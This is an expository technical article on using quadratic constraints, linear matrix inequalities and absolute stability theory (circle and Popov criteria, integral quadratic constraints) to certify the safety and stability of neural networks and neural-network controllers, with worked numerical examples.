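# Quadratic constraints and the S-procedure for certifying neural networks and neural network controllers

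## Neural network certificates and the mathematics they use

A neural network certificate is a mathematical proof that a particular trained network has a stated property for every input in a stated set. The property might be that an image classifier gives the same answer when each pixel changes slightly, or that a vehicle steered by a network returns to its lane from every starting position in some region. Testing cannot provide such a proof when the set is infinite, as it usually is, because tests cover only finitely many inputs.

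The certificates described here come from robust control, the branch of control engineering that proves properties of systems with imprecisely known parts. They treat a network's activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions inside it, as the imprecisely known parts. The analyst replaces each function with some quadratic inequalities that its inputs and outputs always satisfy, called quadratic constraints. A computer then looks for a weighted sum of these constraints that implies the property to be proved. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) used this approach to bound the outputs of a network on its own. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) used it to prove that a machine controlled by a network settles to an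 equilibrium.

### The network, layer by layer

A feedforward network is a function $f$ that passes a vector $x$ through a sequence of layers. Layer $i$ multiplies the previous layer's output by a weight matrix $W^i$, adds a bias vector $b^i$, and applies a scalar activation function $\varphi$ to each entry of the result. With $w^0 = x$ and $\ell$ hidden layers,

$$v^i = W^i w^{i-1} + b^i, \qquad w^i = \varphi(v^i), \qquad i = 1,\dots,\ell,$$

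$$f(x) = W^{\ell+1} w^\ell + b^{\ell+1}.$$

Each entry of $v^i$ is the pre-activation of one neuron, which is the input to its activation function, and the matching entry of $w^i$ is the post-activation, which is the output. The designer chooses $\varphi$ before training, usually with the same function for every neuron, and training sets the weights and biases. The output layer has no activation function.

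Two activation functions recur throughout the literature. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0, v)$, outputs zero for a negative pre-activation $v$ and leaves a positive one unchanged. The hyperbolic tangent, $\tanh(v)$, is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from $-1$ to $1$, with slope 1 at the origin.

The activation functions make it difficult to find the largest value of $f$ over a box. Without them, $f$ would be an affine map, and its maximum would take one line of arithmetic. A network with $n$ ReLU neurons can have up to $2^n$ patterns of active and inactive neurons, each with its own affine map.

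### Safe, unsafe and not certified

The verification question is whether the network $f$ maps every input in a set $X$ to an output in a set $S$ of acceptable outputs. For a classifier, $X$ might contain all images within $\epsilon$ of a given image in every pixel, and $S$ all score vectors in which the correct class scores highest. For a controller, $S$ might be the range of commands that a motor can carry out.

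In *An Introduction to Neural Network Analysis via Semidefinite Programming*, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas formulate safety verification as an optimisation problem. They take a function $J$ that is at most zero exactly on the safe outputs, and define $J^\star$ as the supremum of $J(f(x))$ over $X$. The network is safe if and only if $J^\star \le 0$. Evaluating $J(f(x))$ at any input in $X$ gives a lower bound on $J^\star$, so one can search for a counterexample, an input with $J(f(x)) > 0$, for instance by following gradients. If the search finds none, the network may still be unsafe, because the problem is not convex and the search may have stopped at a local maximum.

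A certificate replaces the true output set $f(X)$, which is generally nonconvex, with an over-approximation, a larger and simpler set that contains it. A common way to build one is to pick a direction $a$ and compute an upper bound $\bar b$ on $a^\top f(x)$ over $X$. The output set then lies in the half-space $a^\top y \le \bar b$, and repeating the calculation for several directions encloses it in a polytope. If the over-approximation lies inside $S$, so does $f(X)$, and the network is safe.

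A small network shows what happens when the enclosure does not fit. Take

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = |x|, \qquad X = [-1, 1].$$

The true outputs fill the interval $[0,1]$. A crude method bounds each neuron separately, finds that each post-activation lies in $[0,1]$, and adds the two ranges to get $[0,2]$. The upper end is twice the truth because the two neurons share an input and can never both output 1. Now try three safety requirements:

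| Requirement | Truth | Result from the bound $f(x) \le 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $f(x) \le 2.5$ | safe | certified |
| $f(x) \le 1.5$ | safe | not certified |
| $f(x) \le 0.9$ | unsafe | not certified |

A method is sound if it never certifies an unsafe network, and complete if it also settles every case. The crude bound is sound but not complete, because it gives the same result for the second requirement as for the third. A certificate therefore proves that a network is safe, but the lack of one is not evidence of danger, since the enclosure may have been too big. A method's conservatism is the gap between what it certifies and what is true, which here is the difference between 2 and 1.

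Verification researchers treat a wrong answer as a much worse failure than an inconclusive one. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe a scoring rule that gives a tool 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong answer.

Quadratic constraint methods can be compared with two other families, linear relaxations and mixed-integer solvers. A linear relaxation encloses each activation function between straight lines over the range of pre-activations that can occur, then bounds the output using only those lines. A mixed-integer solver gives each ReLU a binary variable for its two branches and searches the combinations. This gives the exact answer, but the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

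For a ReLU whose pre-activation ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, the upper line joins the points $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$, as *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes. In the example above, this line is $(v+1)/2$ for both neurons. Adding them gives $(x+1)/2 + (-x+1)/2 = 1$, which is the exact maximum, but the linear relaxation usually gives a looser bound. When the bound is too loose, verifiers use branch and bound. They split the problem into one case with a chosen neuron switched on and another with it off, which removes that neuron's relaxation error, and repeat this until every case is settled. Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 winner, $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, combines branch and bound with linear bounds computed on graphics processors, and uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

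According to the Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas tutorial, linear relaxations become loose for large input sets and large networks. Quadratic constraints can describe an activation function more tightly than linear ones, but they require more computation.

### Quadratic forms, matrix inequalities and semidefinite programs

A quadratic form is an expression $z^\top M z$, where $z$ is a vector and $M$ a symmetric matrix. With two variables,

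$$\begin{bmatrix} z_1 \\ z_2 \end{bmatrix}^\top \begin{bmatrix} p & r \\ r & q \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} z_1 \\ z_2 \end{bmatrix} = p z_1^2 + 2 r z_1 z_2 + q z_2^2 .$$

The matrix is positive semidefinite, written $M \succeq 0$, if this expression is nonnegative for every $z$. It is positive definite, written $M \succ 0$, if the expression is positive for every nonzero $z$. Reversing the signs gives negative semidefinite and negative definite matrices. A 2-by-2 matrix satisfies $M \succeq 0$ exactly when $p \ge 0$, $q \ge 0$ and $pq - r^2 \ge 0$. Such matrices are useful for certificates because one finite check on $M$ proves infinitely many inequalities, one for each $z$.

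Appending a constant 1 to the vector allows linear and constant terms as well. The interval $-1 \le x \le 1$, for example, is the set where $1 - x^2 \ge 0$, and

$$1 - x^2 = \begin{bmatrix} x \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}^\top \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} x \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

A linear matrix inequality, or LMI, requires a matrix that depends affinely on some unknowns to be positive or negative semidefinite. The standard reference is by Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1994), in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*; they write it, in the strict version, as $F_0 + x_1 F_1 + \dots + x_m F_m \succ 0$, with known symmetric matrices $F_i$ and unknown numbers $x_i$. A semidefinite program, or SDP, minimises a linear function of the unknowns subject to LMIs. Here is one with two unknowns:

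$$\text{minimise } p + q \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{bmatrix} p & 1 \\ 1 & q \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0 .$$

The constraint means $p \ge 0$, $q \ge 0$ and $pq \ge 1$, by the 2-by-2 test. The allowed points $(p,q)$ fill the region on and above one branch of a hyperbola. The region is convex, but its edge is curved, so no finite list of linear inequalities describes it. The smallest value of $p + q$ is 2, at $p = q = 1$, where the quadratic form becomes $(z_1 + z_2)^2$, which is never negative.

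The strict version of this constraint is also the smallest case of the Schur complement, which control theorists use constantly. The matrix is positive definite exactly when $q > 0$ and $p - 1/q > 0$. We can therefore replace these conditions, one of which contains $1/q$, with a matrix inequality that is linear in both unknowns. The same method works when the entries are matrix blocks instead of single numbers.

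If all the matrices in an LMI are diagonal, it reduces to ordinary linear inequalities, and the SDP becomes a linear program. Boyd and colleagues explain that the general problem can also be solved in polynomial time, and that interior-point algorithms, which Nesterov and Nemirovskii extended to LMIs in 1988, solve it efficiently in practice. A researcher who has reduced a question to an LMI can therefore solve it with standard software, although the computation is still slow when the matrix has thousands of rows.

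### Feedback loops and Lyapunov functions

When a network controls a machine, each output affects the next input. The simplest model is a discrete-time loop,

$$x(k+1) = A\,x(k) + B\,u(k), \qquad u(k) = f(x(k)),$$

where $x(k)$ is the state at step $k$ (positions and speeds, say), $u(k)$ is the command from the network, and the matrices $A$ and $B$ describe the machine, which control engineers call the plant. An equilibrium is a state $x_*$ that the loop maps to itself. It is stable if trajectories that start close enough to it stay as close as one likes. If they also converge to it, it is asymptotically stable.

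A Lyapunov function proves stability without computing any trajectories. It is a continuous function $V$ that equals zero at the equilibrium, is positive elsewhere, and never increases along the loop's trajectories. Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018) prove in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* that these conditions give stability in discrete time, and that the stability is asymptotic if $V$ strictly decreases at every step away from the equilibrium. The set $\{x : V(x) \le c\}$ is then invariant, meaning that trajectories never leave it, provided that it lies within the region where the decrease holds.

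Almost all the work on quadratic constraints uses a quadratic Lyapunov function, $V(x) = (x - x_*)^\top P (x - x_*)$ with $P \succ 0$, whose invariant sets are ellipsoids. For a linear loop $x(k+1) = A x(k)$ with equilibrium zero, the change in $V$ over one step is $x^\top (A^\top P A - P)\,x$. So the search for a certificate is the search for a matrix $P$ with

$$P \succ 0, \qquad A^\top P A - P \prec 0,$$

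which is an LMI in $P$. Nothing is lost here: as Bof and colleagues show, such a $P$ exists whenever the linear loop is asymptotically stable. With a network in the loop that guarantee disappears, and a failed search again proves nothing.

A loop with a single neuron can be worked out by hand. Let the plant be $x(k+1) = 1.2\,x(k) + u(k)$, so that an uncontrolled state grows by 20% per step, and let the controller be $u = -\tanh(x)$. With $V(x) = x^2$ and $w = \tanh(x)$, the change in $V$ over one step is

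$$(1.2x - w)^2 - x^2 = (0.2x - w)(2.2x - w).$$

This is negative exactly when $w$ lies strictly between $0.2x$ and $2.2x$. For positive $x$, the graph of $\tanh$ stays below the steeper line but crosses the shallower one at $x \approx 4.9995$, and the negative side mirrors this. Trajectories starting between those two crossings converge to zero. From $x = 4$ the next state is about 3.80. From $x = 6$ it is about 6.20, and the state grows without limit because the neuron's output never exceeds 1 in size while the plant adds more than that at each step. No certificate could therefore cover every starting state. The stability condition is now that the graph of the activation function lies between two lines, which control theorists call a sector bound.

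### Isolating the nonlinearities

A real controller has many neurons in several layers, and the calculation above does not extend to it directly, because each layer's nonlinearity sits inside the next. All the methods covered here begin by undoing that nesting. They stack the pre-activations of all layers into one vector $v$ and the post-activations into another vector $w$, and treat both as quantities to be reasoned about side by side. For a network with two hidden layers and output $y$, the result is

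$$\begin{bmatrix} y \\ v^1 \\ v^2 \end{bmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & W^3 & b^3 \\ W^1 & 0 & 0 & b^1 \\ 0 & W^2 & 0 & b^2 \end{bmatrix}}_{N} \begin{bmatrix} x \\ w^1 \\ w^2 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \begin{bmatrix} w^1 \\ w^2 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} \varphi(v^1) \\ \varphi(v^2) \end{bmatrix}.$$

Yin and colleagues use this form, and multiplying out the rows gives back the layer equations. The matrix $N$ contains all the trained numbers. The second equation contains none of them and applies the same scalar function to each neuron separately. Because $v^1$ depends only on $x$, and $v^2$ only on $w^1$, the equations have exactly one solution for each input.

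For a numerical case, feed the earlier $|x|$ network into one more ReLU with bias $-\tfrac12$, so that $y = \max(0, |x| - \tfrac12)$. Numbering the three neurons in order,

$$\begin{bmatrix} y \\ v_1 \\ v_2 \\ v_3 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 0 & -\tfrac12 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} x \\ w_1 \\ w_2 \\ w_3 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad w_j = \max(0, v_j).$$

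At $x = 0.8$ the first two neurons output $0.8$ and $0$, the third has pre-activation $0.3$, and $y = 0.3$.

The relaxation keeps the linear equation exact and replaces $w_j = \varphi(v_j)$ with quadratic inequalities that every true pair $(v_j, w_j)$ satisfies. Some false pairs also satisfy them, so the relaxed network allows all the behaviors of the real network and some others. Any property proved for all of these behaviors therefore holds for the real network. This is the same over-approximation as before, applied to the neurons' graphs instead of the output set.

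Stacking also makes the pre-activations and the output linear functions of one long vector $z = (x, w^1, w^2, 1)$, so a quadratic inequality on any neuron can be written as $z^\top M z \ge 0$ for some matrix $M$ that the weights determine. Input sets and safety requirements described by quadratic inequalities can be written in the same form. The S-procedure, which adds such inequalities with adjustable coefficients, then produces an LMI with one row per input, one per neuron and one for the constant. The LMI has 5 rows for the example above, and 203 for a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, still base their safety analysis on this long vector, with new inequalities for the activation functions.

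For a feedback loop, the row for $y$ also replaces $u$ in the plant equation. The biases cancel when every quantity is measured from its equilibrium value. The result is a linear dynamical system connected to a set of scalar nonlinearities, an arrangement that control theorists began studying in the 1940s in what became absolute stability theory. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) isolates the activation functions of a power-grid controller in this way to apply that theory.

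## Absolute stability theory and early analyses of recurrent networks

Lur'e and Postnikov posed the founding problem of absolute stability theory in 1944. A linear system runs in feedback with one component, perhaps a valve or a motor, whose response curve the engineer knows only roughly:

$$\dot x = Ax - Bw, \qquad y = Cx, \qquad w = \varphi(y).$$

Suppose $\varphi$ satisfies the sector bound $[0, k]$, so that $\varphi(0) = 0$ and the ratio $\varphi(y)/y$ lies between 0 and $k$ for all nonzero $y$. The system is absolutely stable if, for every such $\varphi$, zero is a stable equilibrium and every trajectory converges to it. Control theorists now call this feedback arrangement a Lur'e system. The loop $x(k+1) = 1.2\,x(k) - \tanh(x(k))$ from the previous section is a discrete-time example with one neuron.

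### Aizerman's conjecture

In 1949 Aizerman conjectured that a feedback system is stable for every function $\varphi$ in a sector if the linear system obtained by replacing $\varphi(y)$ with $\kappa y$ is stable for every slope $\kappa$ in the sector. This would have removed the need to test every function separately. Kalman proposed a more cautious version in 1957, in which $\kappa$ must cover all the slopes of $\varphi$ and not just the ratios $\varphi(y)/y$. *Absolute stability, dissipativity and IQCs* (2017), a set of Lund University lecture slides, records that both conjectures are false.

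The trouble is that a nonlinear function acts as a gain that changes with $y$. Each gain, held fixed, may make the motion die out, while moving between them at the right moments keeps it going. A small discrete-time recurrence is enough to see this:

$$y(k+1) = \psi(y(k)) - \tfrac12\, y(k-1).$$

When $\psi(y) = hy$, the recurrence $y_{k+1} = \psi(y_k) - \tfrac12 y_{k-1}$ has characteristic polynomial $z^2 - hz + \tfrac12$, whose roots lie inside the unit circle exactly when $|h| < 1.5$. By Aizerman's reasoning, the recurrence should therefore be stable for any $\psi$ in the sector $[-1, 1]$. Let $\psi$ join the points $(-0.8,\, 0.8)$, $(-0.4,\, -0.3)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(1,\, -0.8)$ by straight segments, and continue beyond the outer two along rays from the origin. The ratios $\psi(y)/y$ at the three nonzero points are $-1$, $0.75$ and $-0.8$, all within $[-1, 1]$. Starting from $1$ and $-0.4$,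 the next three values are $-0.3 - 0.5 = -0.8$, $0.8 + 0.2 = 1$ and $-0.8 + 0.4 = -0.4$, and the cycle repeats forever.

There are also counterexamples in continuous time. Some have both a stable equilibrium and a stable oscillation, and a simulation that starts near the equilibrium does not show the oscillation.

### The circle and Popov criteria

The criteria that replaced the conjecture start from a Lyapunov function. For the circle criterion it is the quadratic $V(x) = x^\top P x$. The sector bound says that $w(y - w/k) \ge 0$, so $V$ must fall along every trajectory if

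$$\frac{dV}{dt} + 2w\left(y - \frac{w}{k}\right) < 0$$

for all $x$ and $w$ that are not both zero. Here $x$ and $w$ are independent variables, and $\varphi$ has dropped out. Substituting the system equations gives an LMI in $P$:

$$\begin{bmatrix} A^\top P + PA & C^\top - PB \\ C - B^\top P & -2/k \end{bmatrix} \prec 0 .$$

Engineers of the 1960s could not solve this by computer, but they could draw a frequency plot. Let $G(s) = C(sI - A)^{-1}B$ be the transfer function of the linear part. The complex number $G(j\omega)$ gives the amplification and phase shift of a sinusoid of frequency $\omega$. If $A$ is stable, a suitable $P$ exists exactly when

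$$\mathrm{Re}\, G(j\omega) > -1/k \quad \text{for every frequency } \omega, \text{ including the limit } \omega \to \infty .$$

This equivalence is a case of the Kalman-Yakubovich-Popov (KYP) lemma, which Yakubovich proved in 1962 and Kalman extended in 1963. The frequency condition follows easily from the existence of $P$, because $V$ returns to its old value after each cycle of a sinusoidal motion, so its average change is zero and $P$ drops out. The converse, that a single $P$ exists if the condition holds at every frequency, is harder to prove. *Input/Output Stability and Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2000), a KTH course page, calls the complete lemma "perhaps the single most important result in control theory". The condition keeps the curve of $G(j\omega)$ in the complex plane to the right of a vertical line. For a general sector $[\alpha, \beta]$, the line becomes a circle, which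 gives the circle criterion its name.

Popov's criterion of 1960 adds an integral of the nonlinearity to the Lyapunov function:

$$V(x) = x^\top P x + 2\eta \int_0^{y} \varphi(s)\,ds .$$

The frequency condition becomes $\mathrm{Re}\,[(1 + j\omega\eta)\,G(j\omega)] > -1/k$, where $\eta$ is a free parameter that may be negative because the sector bound caps the integral at $k y^2/2$. The corresponding matrix inequality is still linear in $P$ and $\eta$. Popov's argument applies only to functions that do not change over time, such as the activation functions of a trained network. The circle criterion also covers functions that vary with time inside the sector.

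Megretski and Rantzer (1995), in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, compare the two criteria on a loop with $G(s) = s^2/(s^3 + 2s^2 + 2s + 1)$ and an actuator that clips its command, after amplification by $k$, to the range $[-1, 1]$. Here

$$\mathrm{Re}\, G(j\omega) = \frac{\omega^2(2\omega^2 - 1)}{1 + \omega^6},$$

whose minimum is about $-0.123$, near $\omega = 0.49$. The circle criterion therefore proves stability for $k < 8.12$. The Popov criterion raises the limit only to 8.90, with $\eta \approx -0.11$. In fact the loop is stable for every positive $k$, which Megretski and Rantzer prove with a multiplier that Zames and Falb devised for monotone functions. So Aizerman's shortcut happens to give the right answer for this actuator, and the two valid criteria miss almost all of the stable range. In the recurrence above the shortcut is wrong, and the discrete-time circle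 criterion stops well short of the trouble: it certifies the sectors $[-\beta, \beta]$ only for $\beta < 0.5$.

### Integral quadratic constraints

Megretski and Rantzer wanted one theorem that would cover these criteria and many others. The version that control engineers usually cite is their journal paper of 1997. They replace $\varphi$ by an operator $\Delta$, which maps a whole input signal $v$ to a whole output signal and so may have memory or delay. The loop, with disturbances $f$ and $e$, is

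$$v = Gu + f, \qquad u = \Delta(v) + e .$$

Stability means that the combined energy of $v$ and $u$ up to any time is at most a constant times that of $f$ and $e$. With hats for Fourier transforms and a star for the conjugate transpose, $\Delta$ satisfies the integral quadratic constraint (IQC) defined by a matrix function $\Pi$ if

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \begin{bmatrix} \hat v(j\omega) \\ \widehat{\Delta(v)}(j\omega) \end{bmatrix}^{*} \Pi(j\omega) \begin{bmatrix} \hat v(j\omega) \\ \widehat{\Delta(v)}(j\omega) \end{bmatrix} d\omega \;\ge\; 0$$

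for every finite-energy signal $v$. A constant $\Pi$ with rows $(0, 1)$ and $(1, -2/k)$ gives the sector inequality integrated over time. Taking $\Pi = \mathrm{diag}(1, -1)$ instead gives the condition that $\Delta$ never amplifies a signal's energy.

The theorem assumes that $G$ is linear, time-invariant and stable, and that $\Delta$ is causal with finite gain. The loop is then stable under three premises:

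1. For every $\tau$ between 0 and 1, the loop with $\tau\Delta$ in place of $\Delta$ is well-posed, meaning that its equations have a unique solution that depends causally on the disturbances.
2. For every such $\tau$, the operator $\tau\Delta$ satisfies the IQC defined by $\Pi$.
3. Write $\Pi_{11}$, $\Pi_{12}$ and $\Pi_{22}$ for the upper-left, upper-right and lower-right blocks of $\Pi$. For some $\epsilon > 0$, at every frequency,

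$$G^{*}\,\Pi_{11}\,G + G^{*}\,\Pi_{12} + \Pi_{12}^{*}\,G + \Pi_{22} \preceq -\epsilon I .$$

Under negative feedback, as in the Lur'e system above, $-\tau\Delta$ replaces $\tau\Delta$ in the first two premises. *Phase Robustness Analysis for Structured Perturbations in MIMO LTI Systems* (2024) states the theorem in that form.

The third premise is the generalised circle criterion. The other two are needed because the proof increases the feedback gradually, from $\tau = 0$ to $\tau = 1$. At $\tau = 0$ there is no feedback, and the loop is stable because $G$ is. Premises 2 and 3 give a bound $\|v\| \le c_0 \|v - \tau G\Delta(v)\|$ with the same constant $c_0$ for all $\tau$. If the loop is stable at one value of $\tau$, it remains stable for all values within $1/(c_0 \|G\| \|\Delta\|)$ of it, so finitely many equal steps reach $\tau = 1$.

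The theorem is false without its second premise. Let $G(s) = (1-s)/(1+s)$, which has gain 1 at every frequency, and let $\Delta$ multiply its input by 2. With $\Pi = \mathrm{diag}(-4, 1)$, the IQC holds with equality, and the expression in premise 3 equals $-4 + 1 = -3$ at every frequency. Yet the loop has a pole at $s = 1/3$ and is unstable. The IQC fails for the gain $2\tau$ at every $\tau \in [0, 1)$, so the proof cannot extend stability from the open loop at $\tau = 0$ to the full loop at $\tau = 1$. In many applications the second premise takes no extra work, because checking $\tau = 1$ is enough when the upper-left block of $\Pi$ is positive semidefinite and the lower-right block is negative semidefinite.

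If $\Delta$ satisfies several IQCs in this way, any sum of them with nonnegative weights can be used in premise 3. The KYP lemma converts the search for the weights into an LMI in the weights and a matrix $P$. Megretski and Rantzer add that if no weights work, some bounded operator satisfies the same IQCs and destabilises the loop. The conservatism therefore comes from the list of IQCs, which may admit a destabilising operator quite unlike the real $\Delta$.

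The matrix $P$ is harder to interpret here than in the circle criterion. An IQC constrains energy over all time and may fail over a finite interval, whereas a Lyapunov argument must hold at every instant. *A Dissipation Inequality Formulation for Stability Analysis with Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Seiler, Packard and Balas, 2010) addresses this mismatch.

### Recurrent networks as Lur'e systems

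A recurrent network feeds its neurons' outputs back into their inputs, so it is a dynamical system even with no plant attached. Hopfield (1984), in *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties*, modelled one as a circuit of amplifiers:

$$C_i \frac{du_i}{dt} = \sum_j T_{ij} V_j - \frac{u_i}{R_i} + I_i, \qquad V_i = g_i(u_i).$$

The voltage $u_i$ is neuron $i$'s pre-activation, $V_i$ its post-activation, $T_{ij}$ the weight from neuron $j$, and $I_i$ a constant input. The constants $C_i$ and $R_i$ are a capacitance and a resistance. This is a Lur'e system with one nonlinearity per neuron, but Hopfield analysed it with an energy function:

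$$E = -\frac12 \sum_{i,j} T_{ij} V_i V_j + \sum_i \frac{1}{R_i} \int_0^{V_i} g_i^{-1}(s)\,ds - \sum_i I_i V_i .$$

If $T_{ij} = T_{ji}$, the derivative of $E$ with respect to $V_i$ is $-C_i\, du_i/dt$. Hence $dE/dt = -\sum_i C_i (du_i/dt)(dV_i/dt)$, which is never positive because $V_i$ increases with $u_i$. The network settles into a minimum of $E$. There may be many minima, which Hopfield wanted because each one stores a memory. Without symmetry, this argument fails because the derivative of $E$ contains the average of $T_{ij}$ and $T_{ji}$ instead of $T_{ij}$.

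The conclusion can collapse with it. Take two neurons with

$$\dot u = -u + T\tanh(u), \qquad T = \begin{bmatrix} d & -a \\ a & d \end{bmatrix}, \qquad d = a = 2 .$$

The only equilibrium is zero, where the linearised system has eigenvalues $1 \pm 2i$, so nearby states spiral outwards. They stay bounded because $\tanh$ is bounded, so in the plane they must approach a permanent oscillation.

Asymmetry alone does not cause oscillation, though. Forti and Tesi (1995), in *New conditions for global stability of neural networks*, studied $\dot x = -Dx + Tg(x) + b$, where $D$ is a positive diagonal matrix and $b$ a constant input, and put a sign condition in place of symmetry. Suppose that some positive diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ satisfies

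$$\Lambda T + T^\top \Lambda \preceq 0 .$$

Then, for every $b$ and any increasing activation functions, the network has exactly one equilibrium, and all trajectories converge to it. If the slopes of the activation functions are at most the entries of a diagonal matrix $L$, it is enough for the inequality to hold strictly with $T - DL^{-1}$ in place of $T$, which is a weaker condition. Both conditions are LMIs in $\Lambda$. The Lyapunov function is Popov's, a quadratic plus a weighted integral for each neuron.

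In the two-neuron example, $D$ and $L$ are identity matrices. With $\Lambda = I$, the weaker condition becomes $2(d - 1) < 0$, which certifies every network with $d < 1$, however large the antisymmetric part $a$. The bound on $d$ cannot be raised in this family, because the equilibrium at zero is unstable for every $d > 1$. The result also serves a different purpose from Hopfield's. A network with a single global equilibrium cannot store several memories, but this property suits a circuit that solves an optimisation problem, which should reach the same answer from any initial state. Forti and Tesi applied their conditions to circuits for linear and quadratic programming.

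*An additive diagonal-stability condition for absolute exponential stability* (2001) relaxed the weight condition further. It requires that for every positive diagonal $D_1$ there be a positive diagonal $D_2$ making $D_2(T - D_1) + (T - D_1)^\top D_2$ negative definite. Any $T$ that satisfies the semidefinite condition above also satisfies this one, with $D_2 = \Lambda$, and the new condition guarantees exponential convergence. In *Maximisation of stability ranges for recurrent neural networks subject to on-line adaptation*, Steil and Ritter (1999) used Popov's theorem and LMIs to compute how far the weights can move during learning before the stability proof fails.

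### Discrete time and trained weights

Recurrent networks that run on a computer update in discrete steps, often through several layers per step. Suykens and Vandewalle (1995), in *Global asymptotic stability criteria for multilayer recurrent neural networks*, wrote such networks as an alternation of linear maps and sector-bounded nonlinearities, which they called an NL$_q$ system. The idea is that $\tanh(v)$ equals $v$ times the gain $\tanh(v)/v$, which lies between 0 and 1. A network without biases then has the form

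$$p(k+1) = P_1 Q_1 P_2 Q_2 \cdots P_q Q_q\, p(k),$$

where the $Q_j$ are fixed weight matrices and the $P_j$ are diagonal matrices of gains that depend on the state, with $\|P_j\| \le 1$. One criterion, as Barabanov and Singh (2015), in *Stability of Discrete Time Recurrent Neural Networks and Nonlinear optimization problems*, state it, asks for positive diagonal matrices $D_j$ with

$$\| D_j Q_j D_{j+1}^{-1} \| < 1, \qquad j = 1, \dots, q, \qquad D_{q+1} = D_1 .$$

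This proves global asymptotic stability. Diagonal matrices commute, so the $P_j$ slip past the $D_j$ without increasing any norm, and $\|D_1 p\|$ shrinks by a fixed factor at each step. The scaling matters a great deal. For a single layer with weight matrix

$$Q = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix},$$

the norm is about 2.12 and an unscaled test fails. With $D = \mathrm{diag}(1, 10)$ the off-diagonal entry drops to 0.2 and the norm to about 0.61.

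*NLq theory* (Suykens, Vandewalle and De Moor, 1997) lists neural state-space models and multilayer Hopfield networks among the cases its form covers, and discusses imposing stability as well as checking it. The test is simple, but it allows gains anywhere from $-1$ to 1, including negative gains that $\tanh$ never produces. Barabanov and Singh report that the diagonal scaling criterion is weaker than the circle criterion.

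Biases are a further difficulty because they move the equilibrium away from zero. In *Stability analysis of discrete-time recurrent neural networks*, Barabanov and Prokhorov (2002) transformed the equations of a trained network with fixed weights and biases into a Lur'e system. The transformation is necessary because the second layer takes as input the first layer's output from the same time step, not the previous one. They then gave LMIs, built from the matrices of the transformed system, whose solution proves global exponential stability. This is close to the modern form of the problem, in which the trained weights are the data and a numerical solver is used to find the proof.

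Kim, Patrón and Braatz (2018) brought the many network types under one representation, the standard nonlinear operator form. Nikolakopoulou, Hong and Braatz (2022) describe it as closely related to Lur'e systems and general enough for deep networks. In discrete time, with every signal measured from its equilibrium value, such a form reads

$$x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bw(k), \qquad v(k) = Cx(k) + Dw(k), \qquad w_i(k) = \phi_i(v_i(k)).$$

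The matrix $D$ now carries connections between neurons within one time step, so the layers need no special treatment. If each $\phi_i$ lies in the sector $[0, 1]$, the basic stability test looks for $P \succ 0$ and a nonnegative diagonal $\Lambda$ with

$$\begin{bmatrix} A^\top P A - P & A^\top P B \\ B^\top P A & B^\top P B \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} C & D \\ 0 & I \end{bmatrix}^\top \begin{bmatrix} 0 & \Lambda \\ \Lambda & -2\Lambda \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} C & D \\ 0 & I \end{bmatrix} \prec 0 .$$

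The first matrix represents the change in $x^\top P x$ over one step. The second represents the sum of the neurons' sector inequalities $w_i(v_i - w_i) \ge 0$, each multiplied by $2\Lambda_{ii}$. A solution proves that a well-posed network converges to its equilibrium from every starting state. Kim, Patrón and Braatz also used slope restrictions on the activation functions, which rule out functions that the sector condition alone allows.

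Barabanov and Singh judge that this family of tests gives "rather weak results" for recurrent networks, partly because some stable systems have no quadratic Lyapunov function. They prefer to start with a set containing all states and cut it down step by step, keeping each new set large enough to contain every possible next state. If the sets shrink to the equilibrium, the network is globally stable. Using polytopes for the sets makes the method more powerful than using a quadratic function, but each cut requires maximizing a nonconvex function. Much of their paper is therefore about conditions under which that function has at most one local maximum on any hyperplane.

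### From global stability to safe outputs

A trained image classifier has no state that could settle or oscillate, so verifying it means checking that a single pass maps every input in the set $X$ to an acceptable output in $S$. Nikolakopoulou and colleagues point out that the standard nonlinear operator form still underlies the safety analysis by Fazlyab and colleagues. The neurons' inequalities, with their diagonal weights $\Lambda$, carry over unchanged. The terms in $P$ drop out because there is no next state, and quadratic inequalities for the input set and the safety requirement replace them. The constant 1 stays in the vector because there is no equilibrium to cancel the biases.

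Restricting the inputs to a bounded set also bounds every pre-activation, and an activation function satisfies tighter inequalities on a bounded interval than on the whole line. A proof of global stability cannot use these tighter inequalities, and a feedback loop may not be globally stable at all. For example, the one-neuron loop $1.2x - \tanh(x)$ converges only from states between about $-5$ and 5. Research on recurrent networks has also moved toward regional analysis. *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems* (La Bella, Farina and colleagues, 2024) gives LMI conditions for both global and regional stability.

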